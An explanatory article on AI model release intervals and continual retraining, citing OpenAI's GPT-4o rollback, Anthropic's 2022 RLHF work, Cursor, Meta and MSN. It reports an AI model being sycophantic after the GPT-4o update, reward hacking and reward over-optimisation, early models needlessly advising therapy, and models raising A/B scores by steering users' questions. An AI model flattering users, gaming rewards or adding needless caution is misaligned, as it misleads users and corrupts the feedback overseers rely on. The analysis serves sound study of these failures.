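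Fresh prompts nevertheless had a clear advantage. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the fresh prompts led to 10.6 percent more use per active user and 1.6 percent more frequent use. Both copies wrote new responses during training, so the comparison measures only the effect of the prompts' age.

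The reward models also quickly became less accurate on new data. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' preferences in 72.5 percent of comparisons from the latest batch it had trained on, but in only 57.2 percent from October's batch. Guessing would give 50 percent. Adding each new batch to the training data brought accuracy on that batch back above 70 percent. A developer who keeps the same reward model for several releases may therefore be training on preferences that no longer apply to current conversations.

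### The GPT-4o rollback

A slow schedule with extensive testing can still fail, as it did for OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them whether or not they were right, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions as a temporary measure. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

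OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) is more specific. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

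Changing the weights of two rewards can make training favor flattery over honesty. Suppose the main reward is 1 for an honest answer and 0.4 for a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward is 0.3 for the honest answer and 1 for the flattering one. If the main reward has 80 percent of the weight, the combined reward is 0.86 for the honest answer and 0.52 for the flattering one. With equal weights, it is 0.65 for the honest answer and 0.70 for the flattering one.

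In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that user feedback likely amplified the shift and that memory made the effects worse in some cases. It does not say that the ratings alone caused the problem, and it did not publish a test that removed the ratings and left everything else unchanged.

"Short-term" here describes the ratings, which record how someone felt about a response just after reading it, not the release schedule. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training and a series of tests. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but a user may have talked to several versions before that becomes clear. Reducing this bias therefore means accepting later feedback that is harder to attribute to any one version.

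OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect of a model trained partly on users' approval. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were positive. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

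### Starting again or continuing

OpenAI trains each major update anew from a pretrained model, and Meta starts each version from Llama 3.1. Anthropic worked the same way in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating reward models and policies roughly once a week. Paid crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose the better of two responses at each turn. The researchers added these choices to all the earlier ones, then trained new reward models and policies on the combined data.

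They did this because reward models become unreliable when a policy gets very high scores. In one experiment, they split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy with one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the scores began to diverge, with the model used in training giving the higher ones. Comparisons between the latest policy's responses add the high-scoring examples that the reward model's training data lacked.

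Bai and colleagues tested the benefit of fresher data with two training runs that used the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from their early models. The other took a third of its comparisons from that set, a third from responses that a reward model had selected as the best of several, and a third from the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model from the second run. This is good evidence that fresher data help, but it does not show whether weekly rounds are better than monthly ones.

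Retraining from an earlier model removes habits that have built up in the parameters. Cursor instead updates the current version. Kongsilp's models also continued each day from the previous night's adapter, which is one reason a bad first night could ruin a whole life. But starting again does not remove a bias in the data or the reward. At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any distress, because training had emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. The researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

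### Accepting a new version only if it passes

A developer can also retrain often but release only the versions that improve on the current one. Zheng, Lu and colleagues did this in *Trinity* (2026) for the system that recommends news and other content on Microsoft's MSN. The system learns to predict clicks from past behavior rather than through reinforcement learning, but it has a similar problem. When Microsoft introduced a new page layout, the few people who used it behaved erratically, and daily retraining made the predictions fluctuate.

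Under their rule, each day's new version replaces the old one only if it ranks items better and is about as well calibrated. Ranking is measured by the chance that the version places a clicked item above an unclicked one, and calibration by how close the predicted number of clicks is to the actual number. If the new version fails either test, the old one stays in use for another day.

| Updating rule | Ranking, established layout | Ranking, new layout | Actual clicks divided by predicted clicks, new layout |
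|---|---|---|---|
| Every daily version | 0.852 | 0.543 | 0.12 |
| Only versions that pass | 0.869 | 0.726 | 0.95 |

Without the tests, the system's ranking score in the new layout was barely above 0.5, which is no better than chance, and it predicted about eight times too many clicks. The tests made little difference in the established layout, where data were plentiful. This fits the calculation that reacting to every result does the most harm when noise is large.

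The size of the effect is uncertain because it was measured on a single week of test data, and Zheng and colleagues do not say how many versions the rule rejected. The published procedure also compares both versions on the data that the new one has just trained on, which gives the new one an unfair advantage. Holding out some of each day's data for the comparison would be safer.

Such tests catch only problems that show up in their measurements, and the time between releases limits what they can measure. Meta can run a seven-day A/B test on every version because it releases one every few weeks. Cursor could release more than 30 versions in those seven days, so it has to check most of them with quicker automatic tests.

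Frequent releases also make it more likely that a harmful version will get through. If each release had a 1 percent chance of passing the tests with a serious fault, a company with 12 releases a year would have about an 11 percent chance of releasing at least one faulty version that year. A company releasing every five hours would expect to release 17 or 18 faulty versions a year. Each of its updates is probably smaller and less risky than a monthly one, and it can replace a bad version within hours if someone notices the fault.

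### Comparing release intervals

Problems appeared at every interval in these records.

| System | Time between versions | Each new version starts from | A reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | As little as 5 hours | The current version | Broken tool calls, too few edits |
| Kongsilp's simulated models | 1 day | The previous night's version | Collapse after false lessons |
| Anthropic's 2022 models | About 1 week | An earlier model | Needless advice to seek therapy, at an earlier stage |
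| Meta's characters | About 5 weeks | Llama 3.1 | Lower engagement with version 12 |
| GPT-4o | About 10 weeks | A pretrained model | Sycophancy |

The table can't show which interval is best, because the systems also differ in reward, users, model size and testing. None of these records includes a comparison of several release intervals with the same reward. Cursor's schedule is closer to what Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call greedy deployment, and Meta's is closer to lazy deployment, but neither company tested the other's schedule on its own product.

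The closest thing to a test of update frequency comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests search queries on the site's home page and learns from clicks. It reports that turning on daily reinforcement learning updates raised the click-through rate in a ten-day A/B test. This supports daily updates over none, but it doesn't show whether hourly or weekly updates would have done better. Clicks were also the reward, so the result can't rule out reward hacking, and a ten-day test can't show whether the gain lasts for months.

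Even a well-run A/B test can mislead when users adapt to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its score by leading people to ask the kinds of questions it already answers well, without answering any particular question better. A test can also miss a real improvement, because people who have learned that the old model fails at some task may never ask the new one to try it. A short test of a new release would be especially prone to both errors.

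Companies also choose what to publish. Cursor described two cases of reward hacking that it found and fixed, and Meta explained its failed version in a paper about a successful program. OpenAI wrote about sycophancy after millions of people had seen it. Failures that a company fixed quietly or never noticed are missing from these accounts, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how often any schedule goes wrong.
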